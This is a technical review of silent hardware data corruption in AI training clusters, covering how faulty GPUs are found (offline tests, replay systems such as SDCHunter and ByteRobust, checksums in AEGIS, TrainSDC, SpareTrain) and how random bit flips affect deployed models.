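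Early training may also be unusually fragile. Tyagi and colleagues found this with simulated faults, and the 12 faulty machines behaved the same way. At a high learning rate, training from scratch diverged on one of them. When training started from a checkpoint saved on a healthy machine after the warm-up, the worst final loss was only 0.05% above a healthy machine's. Experiments on the first few thousand steps could therefore overstate the damage to a mature model.

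Other differences make large runs more vulnerable. One of the 12 machines produced NaNs only with the widest of three models, perhaps because the larger computation used more of the faulty circuits. A large run also has more GPUs that could fail and more time for errors to accumulate. But it averages gradients over many more replicas, so moderate errors shrink further. The experiments can't show which of these effects is stronger, because they vary the model's size only slightly and never use more than 16 GPUs.

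## How are faulty chips found?

Data-centre operators look for faulty chips before a training job starts, between jobs, and when a job goes wrong. A fault does the least harm if they find it before the job, but most faults get past the early tests.

### Tests before a job

Manufacturers first test chips at the factory. One test, burn-in, applies extra voltage and heat so that weak chips fail there rather than in a customer's data centre. Burn-in misses some, as the early-life failures among Google's chips show.

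Ma and colleagues describe how a cloud provider tests each machine again after installing it. Stress tests load the arithmetic circuits and the links between chips, and then the machine trains a small language model. The provider compares the output with correct results computed in advance, and any difference points to a silent fault. The provider repeats the tests when a customer returns a machine, even if the customer noticed nothing wrong. But it can't test a machine while a customer is using it, so a machine in a large training run can go untested for months.

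Mitra and colleagues list how Google found the defective machines on one widely used server platform. Each row counts only machines that the rows above had missed:

| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines | Per million machines |
|---|---|---|
| A few days of tests before deployment | 12% | 479 |
| Tests in idle moments or while out of service | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
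| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

Some machines in the lower rows were probably healthy when Google first tested them. The table also includes machines whose defects only cause crashes, so it doesn't give a detection rate for silent errors alone.

Crashes can still lead engineers to a silent fault. In ordinary processors, Google suspects a core if at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes within 30 days happened on that core, with at least five crashes in at least three different places in the code. A software bug would tend to cause crashes in the same place each time. In over 70% of these cases, further tests confirmed that the core caused silent errors. Fewer than 10% were false alarms.

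### Testing machines in service

The basic test is to run a computation with a known answer and compare the result. A machine can't do useful work during the test, so operators have to decide when to run it. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Meta, describes two ways to schedule the tests. Operators can test a machine whenever it is already out of service for maintenance, which interrupts little work but leaves some machines untested for a long time. Or they can test every machine on a fixed schedule, such as every 15 days, and accept the lost work.

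Meta also tests machines while they work. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) compares the company's two main tools over more than three years of use. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of service, and Ripple runs tests alongside live work. According to Meta (2022), Ripple can find 70% of the corruptions in the fleet within 15 days, while Fleetscanner may need about six months for the same share. Ripple is probably faster because it runs more tests. SiliconANGLE (2022) reports 2.5 billion Ripple tests a month, compared with 68 million maintenance tests in total up to then.

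According to Meta's post, only tests during maintenance can find the remaining 30%. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* reports that Fleetscanner covered 93% of one family of defects, including 23% that Ripple could not reach, and that Ripple alone covered 7%. These figures are consistent if both tools could find 70% of the faults, only Fleetscanner 23% and only Ripple 7%. In that case, Fleetscanner would miss some of that 30%. The shares add up to 100%, so they leave out any faults that neither tool found.

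Newer chips from Nvidia, Intel and others can also run scan tests in the data centre. A scan test loads chosen patterns of 0s and 1s directly into a chip's internal circuits and compares the output with a stored answer. It's easier to test every part of a chip this way than with ordinary programs, which may never use a faulty circuit in a way that exposes the fault. Mitra and colleagues see promise in these tests but warn that today's patterns are designed to find simplified faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, and often catch real defects only by luck.

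### Why short tests fail

No test can cover every input. Two 32-bit numbers can form $2^{64}$ different pairs, and a chip that multiplied a billion pairs per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Testers therefore run a sample of inputs repeatedly, hoping that a faulty chip will make a mistake.

Suppose a faulty GPU makes an error with probability $p$ in each run of a test, independently of the other runs. The probability that $n$ runs are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of at least one error, the tester needs

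$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Errors | Runs needed | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 runs | 150 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 9.5 years |

Zheng and colleagues studied defective GPUs whose error rates ranged from an error in every replay to one in 100 million replays, so no single test length suits them all. Testing is much faster when each run is short. If the test is one operation that takes 10 microseconds, 300 million runs take only 50 minutes, but the tester has to know which operation to repeat and with which inputs.

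The same rule works for errors per hour. The median defective AI chip at Google gave one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checked computation, so a test would have to run for about 3,300 hours, or four and a half months, to have a 95% chance of catching it. An eight-hour test would catch it less than 1% of the time. Because errors tend to come in bursts, these chances are even lower in practice.

All of this assumes that the test can trigger the fault. If a chip fails only in one operation or for certain inputs, a test that doesn't include that operation or those inputs has a $p$ of zero and won't find the fault however long it runs.

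### How many faulty GPUs do offline tools find?

Offline tools test a GPU while no training job is running on it. Nvidia's own tool is called Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD). GPU-Burn, a free program, keeps a GPU busy with matrix multiplications. Three papers from ByteDance disagree on how well such tools work. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that EUD finds 70% of faulty machines, but the other two papers report much lower scores:

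| Source | Tool | Faulty machines or GPUs found |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | EUD | 70% |
| Lei and colleagues | vendor's diagnostics | 2 of 8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | hardware tools such as EUD | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn | 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two rows. If the diagnostics caught 70% of such machines, they would find two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time.

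Lei and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to earlier screening, because their eight machines had all passed strict stress tests before entering production. Suppose a test finds 70 out of 100 faulty GPUs and engineers remove them. If they run the same test again, it will find few of the other 30, because it is bad at detecting those faults. Both scores can therefore be correct. The 70% is probably a better guide to a new fleet, and the lower figures are probably a better guide to one that engineers have already screened.

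Every score in the table may also be too high, because the researchers could only include faults that some method had found.

Diagnostics also cause some problems. Wan and colleagues report that false alarms led ByteDance to remove healthy machines from jobs. In another case, EUD undid a clock-speed setting and the GPUs then ran more slowly. The tests also take a long time. One fault that affected only certain number formats took more than eight hours of stress testing to find.

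### Making training repeatable

After a job goes wrong, engineers can replay the part that failed and compare the results with those from healthy GPUs, so they no longer have to guess which operations and inputs might expose the fault. Training must be deterministic for this to work, because otherwise rounding differences would make even healthy GPUs produce different results.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Neither answer is a hardware error. In training, several things can change the order of the additions:

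- Many GPU threads may add their results to the same place in memory. They use atomic operations, which stop two threads from interfering with each other but let them go in whatever order they arrive.
- If a network card fails or a connection slows down, the communication software may choose a different route for combining gradients.
- On a smaller cluster, the training software may divide up the model differently or choose other kernels. Engineers therefore can't just repeat a job from thousands of GPUs on a few dozen and expect the same numbers.

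Zheng and colleagues describe how ByteDance removed these differences. Its engineers kept the communication method and the order of messages the same in every run, and turned off the automatic choice of the fastest kernel. Where threads could add numbers in any order, they rewrote the kernels to add them in a fixed order. Training still uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data, but the software can regenerate the same numbers in a replay.

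ByteDance keeps these settings on during normal training so that a replay matches the original job. The time per training step changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging time fell by 70%. The small effect on speed may depend on how well the engineers rewrote the kernels, so other companies might lose more speed.

Replay finds a fault only if the error recurs. It works for a defective GPU, but a particle strike or an attacker's one-time bit flip could leave the hardware undamaged.

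### SDCHunter

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, which uses replay to find a defective GPU among thousands. In their measurements, taking a fingerprint after every kernel made training take nearly eight times as long. Taking fingerprints only when GPUs exchanged data added 4.3% to training time, but this could identify only the faulty GPU, not the operation that failed. SDCHunter therefore first runs a few low-overhead checks across the whole cluster, then examines a small part of it closely.

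The search begins when something looks wrong, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. SDCHunter goes back to the latest checkpoint and splits the data-parallel replicas into two halves. Both halves get the same data, so each replica in one half has a counterpart in the other that should compute exactly the same numbers.

The GPUs within each replica work in stages. One group computes the first layers and passes its results to the next group, and so on. SDCHunter takes a fingerprint of the results at each handover and compares it with the twin's. This can catch errors from many operations that SDCHunter doesn't check directly, because the errors usually carry over into later results.

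If twins disagree, one of them is faulty, but the comparison doesn't reveal which, so SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare healthy machines to find out. The job then drops the faulty replica and continues from the last verified checkpoint without waiting for anyone to identify the faulty GPU.

The rest of the search takes place outside the training job. SDCHunter replays the failed step on the suspect replica and on a healthy one, this time comparing fingerprints of all the intermediate tensors. The first mismatch identifies the operation that failed and the GPU that ran it. Engineers then test that GPU with hardware tools. If it passes, they replay the failed work on it repeatedly until they isolate an operation that reproduces the error.

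This can go wrong if both twins make exactly the same mistake, but that is unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail in different ways. A more serious problem is that the error may not come back during the replay. According to Zheng and colleagues, the first phase needs fewer than 100 training steps. By the $3/p$ rule, 100 steps are enough for 95% confidence only if the error occurs in at least 3% of them. If it occurred in one step out of 100 million, the chance of seeing it again in 100 steps would be one in a million. Zheng and colleagues say that SDCHunter found GPUs with error rates that low, but their "replays" may have been much smaller than a training step. They don't reconcile the two figures.

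### ByteRobust's two-way search

Wan and colleagues describe an earlier ByteDance system, ByteRobust, which handles all kinds of failures in training jobs. When the loss becomes NaN, ByteRobust first runs the standard diagnostics. Every machine then trains a small reference model for one step from fixed weights and inputs, and ByteRobust removes any machine whose output differs. If this finds nothing, it restarts the job, and if the job fails again, it undoes recent changes to the code. It searches for the faulty machine by replay only after these steps.

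The search divides the machines into groups in two different ways. Take 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, of which number 13 is faulty:

1. In the first round, each group has four consecutive machines, and all six groups replay a reduced version of the job. The group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails.
2. In the second round, machines with the same remainder after division by six form a group. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails.

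Only machine 13 is in both groups. Two rounds are also enough for a much larger cluster, as long as there are at least as many groups as machines in each group.

ByteRobust's search works only if the error appears in both rounds. If the error has a 50% chance of appearing in each, the search works only 25% of the time. With SDCHunter, a single mismatch is enough to identify which twins to examine. SDCHunter also replays the original model, whereas ByteRobust uses fewer layers, so a fault that depends on particular inputs may not recur. ByteRobust's search assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case.

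ByteDance needed the two-way search for only 1.23% of failures across 19 large jobs. Removing a machine after a routine check resolved 32.52%, and restarting the job resolved 22.70%. These percentages would fit a total of 163 failures, with only two needing the search, which is too few to judge how reliable it is.

ByteRobust, like SDCHunter, gets the job running again before anyone knows the exact cause. When one job froze, it removed a group of six machines. Engineers then stress-tested them for several days and found that two had defective circuits. Keeping four healthy machines idle for that long wastes much less computing time than stopping a job on thousands of GPUs.

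### How well does SDCHunter work?

Zheng and colleagues report that affected jobs resumed within an hour and that confirming the defective GPU took less than another hour, whereas debugging had previously taken days. In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, SDCHunter slowed training by less than 4%.

They also compared it with other methods in two ways. They checked how many confirmed defective GPUs each method detected, and then how many errors it detected when they deliberately changed numbers during training:

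| Method | Defective GPUs detected | Injected faults detected | Average delay in steps | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss | 25% (loss or gradient norm) | 16% | 127 | 0% |
| Watching the gradient norm | 25% (loss or gradient norm) | 17% | 109 | 0% |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| Hardware Sentinel, which looks for suspicious software failures | 17.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
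| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
| Saving and comparing every tensor | 100% | 100% | 0 | over 1,000% |

Hardware Sentinel scored low, but at Google, crashes and similar events exposed about half of the defective machines. However, Google also counted chips that fail visibly, while Zheng and colleagues tested only GPUs with silent errors.

SDCHunter was tested only on GPUs that ByteDance had already confirmed as defective, so its 100% is not an independent detection rate. The test appears to have used 40 GPUs, judging by the percentages (17.5% is seven out of 40), and SDCHunter had also found 40 defective GPUs in production. If these are the same GPUs, a score of 100% was guaranteed. The test may also understate how well the offline tools work, since GPUs that failed a test before deployment would never have reached SDCHunter.

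The 91% for injected faults is more informative, because the researchers knew about every error they introduced. SDCHunter presumably missed the rest because later computation masked the errors before they reached a handover between stages. But this test measures only whether SDCHunter detects an error that occurs, not how often a real fault fails to recur during a replay.

The production total is also ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues write in some places that SDCHunter handled 40 incidents and in others that it found 40 defective GPUs. Both can be true if each GPU caused one incident before engineers removed it, but one GPU can also cause several.

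SDCHunter also starts searching only after a visible problem occurs. Most of the incidents in the AEGIS study caused no visible failure, so they might never have triggered a search for the GPUs responsible. Catching such errors requires continuous checks inside the running job.

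## How is corruption caught and undone during training?

An offline test can compare a GPU's output with a stored answer, but during training nobody knows the right answer in advance. Engineers can instead watch for unusual numbers, check results against an equation that correct results must satisfy, compare two runs of the same computation, or run everything twice. The method they choose must also slow training very little, because a 5% slowdown on 10,000 GPUs loses as much computing capacity as 500 GPUs provide.

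### Watching for unusual numbers

A training job already computes the loss, the gradient norm and the optimizer's running averages, so monitoring them takes very little extra compute. The loss and gradient norm did not reveal most of ByteDance's defective GPUs, and researchers have since looked for signals closer to where the corruption occurs.

Yi He and colleagues worked out what conditions a fault must meet to spoil training, such as extreme values in the optimizer's averages, and set bounds on those values. The check takes 24 to 32 lines of code and slows training by 0.003% to 0.025%. Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language-model training can become extreme without any fault, which makes a bound hard to justify. An out-of-bounds gradient also triggers a rollback even if it would have done no harm.

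Their own monitor looks at how far the optimizer is about to move the weights. At each step $t$ it computes the typical size of the update in each group of weights and takes the largest, $R_t$. It then raises an alarm if

$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average change in $R_t$ during warm-up, $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the value they chose, a rise of 1 in the gradient norm means that $R_t$ must change by 20 times its usual amount to trigger an alarm. If the gradient norm rises by 10,000, a fifth of the usual amount is enough. An infinite or NaN gradient norm always triggers an alarm. But if the norm stays finite and doesn't rise, the threshold is infinite, so the monitor can't detect the error at all.

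In the original tests, on a single GPU, the monitor slowed training by about 1% and gave no false alarms in healthy runs. When Xia and colleagues tested it on their own injected errors, with ten wrong numbers per injection, it removed about 40% of the damage to the final loss and slowed training by 11% to 12%. They don't explain the larger slowdown. A detector by Yu and colleagues, which uses machine learning to recognise faults, removed less than 6% of the damage, although Xia and colleagues had not trained it for these models.

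Xia and colleagues' system, TrainSDC, includes a monitor on the residual connections, where a block's output is added to its input. The monitor measures how much the typical size of the numbers grows there and compares each replica's growth with the median of the others. This growth should be similar across replicas because they have the same weights, even though they process different data. The monitor raises an alarm only if one replica deviates far more than usual and at least 1.5 times as much as the replica with the next-largest deviation.

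Together, this monitor and a separate check on queries and keys caught 41% to 43% of forward-pass injections that corrupted ten numbers, and 78% to 86% of those that corrupted 100,000. They gave one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps. Errors in the attention scores and weights made up 29% of the misses, probably because the softmax limits how much they change the size of the output.

### Checksums

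Matrix multiplication takes up much of the time in training, and there is a cheap way to check it. Take this example:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. We can also get these sums without using $AB$. The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by those two numbers gives

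$$1\times11+2\times15=41, \qquad 3\times11+4\times15=93.$$

In general, if $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $(AB)\mathbf{1}=A(B\mathbf{1})$.

Now suppose one bit flips and the 22 in $AB$ becomes 86. (In binary, 22 is 0010110 and 86 is 1010110.) The first row now adds up to 105 instead of 41, which reveals an error. The second column adds up to 136 instead of 72, so the wrong number must be in the first row and second column. Subtracting the difference of 64 corrects it.

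The check takes little computation because it uses sums instead of a full matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the row check takes about 17 million, plus some additions.

A checksum misses errors that cancel out, such as +64 and −64 in the same row. It also can't detect a number in $A$ or $B$ that was already wrong before the multiplication, because both calculations use it. Altenbernd and colleagues add that a similar equation is hard or impossible to find for many non-linear operations.

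#### Why rounding hides errors

The sums in the example match exactly because they use small whole numbers. In training, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, so the check has to allow some difference. With bfloat16, that allowance has to be large.

Between 512 and 1,024, for instance, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart, so rounding can change a result by up to 2. In a row of 4,096 such results, the rounding errors partly cancel but typically still add up to about 74, so an error of 64, like the one in the example, would be indistinguishable from rounding.

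This may be why Ma and colleagues had little success with checksums on their faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest instead that the faults were outside the matrix circuits, in which case even a perfect checksum on matrix multiplication would have missed them.

AEGIS, Lei and colleagues' system at ByteDance, gets around the rounding problem by computing its row sums from 32-bit results, before they are rounded to bfloat16. The matrix circuits in modern GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in 32-bit precision, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 65,536 times closer together than bfloat16 numbers.

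To measure the benefit, Lei and colleagues injected errors of different sizes. The unit in this table is the typical difference between the two 32-bit checksums on healthy hardware:

| Size of the error | Detected with bfloat16 sums | Detected with 32-bit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

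The bfloat16 sums needed errors roughly 10,000 times larger for similar detection. They also failed in production, where they never located a fault.

The 32-bit results exist only inside the program that does the multiplication, so the checksum has to be built into that program. This can be difficult because most of these multiplications run in closed software from the chip vendors, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) explains.

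AEGIS also needs a threshold for how large a difference must be to raise an alarm. The usual rounding difference depends on the size of the activations, so AEGIS adjusts the threshold during training, for example by doubling it after an alarm and halving it after a period without alarms. It could therefore miss a moderate error just after a false alarm.

Setting a threshold is harder if healthy hardware gives different results when it repeats a computation. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) reports that all 44 test cases gave identical bits every time on one Nvidia Tesla T4. This may not be true of other GPUs.

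#### An equation for attention

AEGIS checks attention separately, using the fact that each token's attention weights add up to 1. Let $P$ be the attention weights, $V$ the values, with one row per token, and $O=PV$ the outputs. Let $dV$ and $dO$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to $V$ and $O$.

The value of token $i$ contributes to the output of every token $t$ in proportion to $P_{ti}$, so its gradient is

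$$dV_i=\sum_t P_{ti}\,dO_t, \qquad\text{or}\qquad dV=P^{T}dO.$$

Adding up the rows of $dV$ gives

$$\sum_i dV_i=\sum_t\Big(\sum_i P_{ti}\Big)dO_t=\sum_t dO_t,$$

because the sum in brackets is 1. In matrix form this is $\mathbf{1}^{T}dV=\mathbf{1}^{T}dO$. AEGIS only has to add up the columns of two matrices and compare the sums.

Suppose two tokens have attention weights (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and $dO$ contains 2 and 4. Then $dV$ contains $1\times2+0.25\times4=3$ and $0\times2+0.75\times4=3$, so the entries of $dV$ and $dO$ both add up to 6. If the lowest exponent bit of the 0.75 flips, it becomes 1.5. The second entry of $dV$ is then 6, the sum is 9, and the check fails.

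The check also covers several earlier steps. FlashAttention doesn't store $P$ but recomputes it in the backward pass from the queries, the keys and a normalising number saved in the forward pass. An error in any of these calculations usually stops the weights from adding up to 1.

However, the equation still holds if a query was wrong before it reached the attention block or if a value in $V$ is wrong, because the weights still add up to 1. Other checks have to catch those errors.

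*ATTNChecker* (2024) describes another checksum method for attention, which also repairs the errors it finds. In Xia and colleagues' tests with ten wrong numbers per injection, the method reduced the largest jump in the loss by about 70% but barely changed the final loss. This makes sense because it protects only attention, and most of the lasting damage in those tests came from errors in gradients. It slowed training by 8% on one model and 37% on the other, although its developers describe the overhead as negligible.

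#### Confirming an alarm

A checksum mismatch may come from unusual rounding, so AEGIS repeats the suspicious computation before it reports an error. For most matrix multiplications $AB$, it saves the row of $A$ with the largest mismatch and the corresponding row of the result. It doesn't need to save $B$, which holds the weights and is still in memory. AEGIS later multiplies the saved row by $B$ again and compares every bit of the new result with the saved one.

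To avoid slowing training, AEGIS does this while the GPU waits for data from another stage of the model. It also reserves a short period at the end of each training step for any remaining repeats.

### Comparing repeated computations

To save memory, many training jobs discard most of their activations after the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. If training is deterministic, both computations should give exactly the same bits, so AEGIS takes a fingerprint each time and compares the two fingerprints. The comparison needs no allowance for rounding, and it works for normalisation and other operations that have no convenient equation.

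The fingerprint is an XOR of all the numbers in the tensor. For each bit position, it records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A single flip changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same bit position cancel out. This is a weakness because some faulty circuits flip the same bit in several neighbouring values. Xia and colleagues add a second fingerprint that mixes each number with its position in the tensor, which makes such cancellations less likely.

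AEGIS takes a fingerprint only after the last operation in each repeated sequence, because an earlier error will normally change the final result too. Rounding can occasionally absorb a small error, and then AEGIS does not detect it, even though the backward pass may have used the wrong intermediate value.

A fault that causes exactly the same error both times would also pass the comparison. Every incident Lei and colleagues observed was irregular, but AEGIS confirms an error only when two results differ, so its records can't show how common perfectly repeatable faults are. SDCHunter is less likely to miss such faults because it compares different machines.

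#### Queries and keys

Errors in queries and keys barely affect the loss at first, so TrainSDC computes both twice in every layer and compares fingerprints of the two results. In tests, this caught every error that Xia and colleagues injected into the queries and keys. The method assumes that errors don't repeat so, like AEGIS, it could miss a fault that gives the same wrong answer twice.

TrainSDC also scales the gradients so that bit flips are less likely to enlarge them, which reduces the damage from errors without detecting them. To see how often the scale needs adjusting, the team examined 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, an open language model. After the early part of training, one scale worked from step 4,000 to step 78,000, and a second worked until training ended at step 143,000.

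With all three protections, TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on the Qwen model. When each injection introduced 100,000 wrong numbers, the system missed 14% to 22% of the forward-pass errors. Those misses probably did little harm, because the final loss was still less than 0.001 above that of a healthy run.

#### Replaying suspicious steps

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training a model on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each. The system immediately repeated any training step whose metrics looked suspicious and compared checksums of intermediate results from each chip to find where the error began. In earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

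The system replayed about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of the replays revealed real hardware corruption. In 100,000 steps, that would be 250 replays and 15 real errors. The other 94% or so were false alarms, but each used only one extra step, so Google could use a sensitive trigger.

The rate of 15 errors per 100,000 steps is a minimum, because the system never replayed a step whose metrics looked normal. Most of the incidents AEGIS detected caused no visible failure. Google's metrics may catch some errors of that kind, but probably not all.

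### Running everything twice

The most thorough check is to run every operation twice and compare the results. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by treating the recomputation of activations as the second run of the forward pass. The backward pass, which training normally runs only once, and any other operation that isn't recomputed still need a separate second run.

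SpareTrain repeats these operations while the GPU waits for data from other GPUs, so it has to keep their inputs in memory until then. Park and colleagues explain that if memory runs short, SpareTrain repeats the quickest operations immediately and postpones the rest. For mixture-of-experts models, it decides part of this schedule during training, because the amount of work depends on which experts the model sends each piece of text to.

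On up to 32 GPUs, SpareTrain slowed training by 3% to 14% compared with unprotected training, and was 12% to 35% faster than running everything twice. These figures imply that duplication kept more than 60% of normal speed. Repeating the arithmetic doesn't double the length of a step, because GPUs also spend time communicating and waiting.

Park and colleagues call the detection complete, but the second run uses the same GPU, so an error that recurs identically could still go undetected. The system also depends on idle time, and a job on thousands of GPUs may have more or less of it than their test cluster.

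### AEGIS in production

AEGIS has the most extensive published record of these systems. With every check switched on, it slowed training by at most 2.6% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. ByteDance reduced this to 0.86% in production by applying the checksums to only a sample of computations. Fingerprints caught 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums, including the warnings described below, caught six. The checksums ran less often and covered fewer types of operation, so these counts are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

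Lei and colleagues also ran the training task ten times on each of their eight faulty machines. AEGIS detected a fault on all eight, though no single type of check detected faults on all of them. If AEGIS had found these machines in the first place, this result isn't surprising.

AEGIS's one known miss was an error outside the model's main layers. In another case, it reported a mismatch on healthy hardware because a bug in the training software had made a program write to the wrong part of memory. This wasn't SDC, but engineers still needed to fix it.

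AEGIS also gives warnings about errors it can't confirm. At the end of each step, it compares checksum differences across replicas, and warns if one is around a million times larger than the value that 90% of replicas stay below. There were 21 warnings in production:

| Source of the warning | Number |
|---|---|
| GPUs with a fault that engineers could reproduce | 11 |
| One suspicious GPU, over a month | 6 |
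| Three different GPUs during warm-up | 3 |
| Not explained | 1 |

Lei and colleagues think the warm-up warnings came from the unusual numbers that occur early in training. The six repeated warnings are harder to dismiss, because healthy GPUs shouldn't keep standing out. Just over half of all warnings led to a confirmed fault, so a warning is a good reason to test a GPU but not proof that it is defective.

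### How the methods compare

| Method | What it checks | Slowdown | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer bounds (He) | extreme values in the optimizer | 0.003% to 0.025% | errors within the bounds |
| Update monitor (Altenbernd and colleagues) | sudden changes in weight updates | 1% in its own tests, 11% to 12% in Xia and colleagues' | errors that don't raise the gradient norm |
| *ATTNChecker* | extreme errors in attention | 8% and 37% in Xia and colleagues' tests | errors outside attention |
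| TrainSDC (Xia and colleagues) | queries, keys and residual connections | 1.65% and 6.76% | over half of forward errors that affect only ten numbers |
| AEGIS (Lei and colleagues) | matrix products, attention, repeated activations | 0.86% with sampling | computations it doesn't sample or cover |
| Step replay (*Gemini 2.5*) | steps with suspicious metrics | about 0.25% of steps repeated | errors that leave the metrics normal |
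| SpareTrain (Park and colleagues) | every operation | 3% to 14% | errors that recur identically |

The slowdowns come from different models and clusters, so small differences between them mean little. Only AEGIS and Google's replay have been shown in published results to work on real faults in large training runs. The evidence for most of the other methods comes from injected errors, and a method can do well on injected errors if they resemble the ones it was built to catch.

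### Undoing the damage

The remedy that takes the least compute is to repeat the affected step before the optimizer changes the weights. When Altenbernd and colleagues did this after every alarm, all three of their models finished with the same loss as in healthy runs. However, they switched off the injected fault during each repeat, as did Xia and colleagues, whereas a defective GPU might make another error. If its errors were independent and affected one step in 1,000, the repeat would be clean 99.9% of the time, but real errors often come in bursts, which makes a second error more likely.

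If the error has already reached the weights, engineers can go back to a checkpoint. In a job on 10,000 GPUs that takes 10 seconds per step and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, this means repeating 250 steps on average, even if the error is detected immediately. Those steps take about 7,000 GPU-hours, compared with 28 GPU-hours for repeating one step.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the number of steps engineers have to repeat, and Wan and colleagues tested a system that saves one after every step. But they don't help much if detection is slow. If engineers discover an error 2,000 steps after it occurs, they have to repeat at least those 2,000 steps, however many checkpoints they saved in between.

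Checksums on both rows and columns can locate and correct a single wrong number without repeating any work, as in the example with 86. According to *ATTNChecker*, repairing attention errors this way reduces recovery overhead by up to 49 times compared with traditional methods such as checkpoints. This works best for isolated errors. If a faulty circuit corrupts a whole block of results, the row and column sums may not contain enough information to reconstruct it.

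These remedies don't repair the hardware, so operators also have to remove a defective GPU from the job. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google kept spare machines ready to replace defective ones when it trained its first Gemini models.

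## How much more damage does a chosen bit flip do than a random one?

A training run can often recover from an error, but a finished model gets no more updates, so a flipped weight affects every answer until someone reloads the weights.

How much an attacker gains by choosing the bit depends heavily on the number format. A random flip has a real chance of ruining some floating-point models. In models with integer weights, random flips are usually harmless, but a few carefully chosen ones can still ruin the model.

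### Random errors in a recommendation model

Meta uses a measure called the Parameter Vulnerability Factor (PVF) to decide which parts of a model need the most protection from hardware faults. Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, define it as the probability that corrupting a given parameter, or group of parameters, makes the model's output wrong. They estimate it by running $N$ trials, each with a new random flip and a new input, and counting the number $D$ in which a correct answer becomes wrong:

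$$\text{PVF} = \frac{D}{N}.$$

The main example is a model that predicts whether a user will click on something. Its weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers, and each PVF comes from a million trials. One random flip in the model's final layers made the prediction wrong in 0.4% of trials, and 128 flips did so in 40%. For most of the embedding tables, a single flip had an effect in fewer than one trial in a million. These tables hold rows of numbers for categories of users and items, and each prediction reads only a few rows, so most flips are in rows it doesn't use.

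The 0.4% could arise because one flip in 250 ruins every answer, or because every flip ruins one answer in 250. Accidental flips would cause the same expected number of wrong answers either way, but in the first case an attacker could disable the model completely by choosing one of the harmful flips.

The harm seems to be concentrated in a small share of flips, since the top exponent bit had the highest PVF and the lowest bits had a PVF of zero. The damage also depended on the part of the model. In a small language model that sorts news articles, flips in the weights that compute attention values did more harm than flips in those for queries and keys. Jiao and colleagues say this is probably because the softmax limits the effect of a wrong query or key, the same reason given for errors during training.

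### Random errors in language models

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 sets of questions. The models computed in FP16, the 16-bit format with five exponent bits. In each trial, they flipped one random bit in a weight or an activation while the model answered one question. Average accuracy across the three models fell by at most about 5 percentage points.

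Weight errors and activation errors did different kinds of harm:

| Questions | When the bit flipped | No error | Activation error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | while the model produced its first token | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | while the model read the question | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.2% |

In BoolQ, the first token is the whole answer, so an activation error while the model computes that token can change the answer directly. A program may need hundreds of tokens. An activation error that doesn't change the result immediately often has no later effect, but a wrong weight is used to compute every token.

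These figures understate how much worse a weight error is than an activation error in a deployed model. Each trial covered only one question, while a real flipped weight would remain for all the questions that follow. If a typical flip lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, an activation error would cause 0.02 extra wrong answers on average, while a weight error that lasts for a million questions would cause 20,000.

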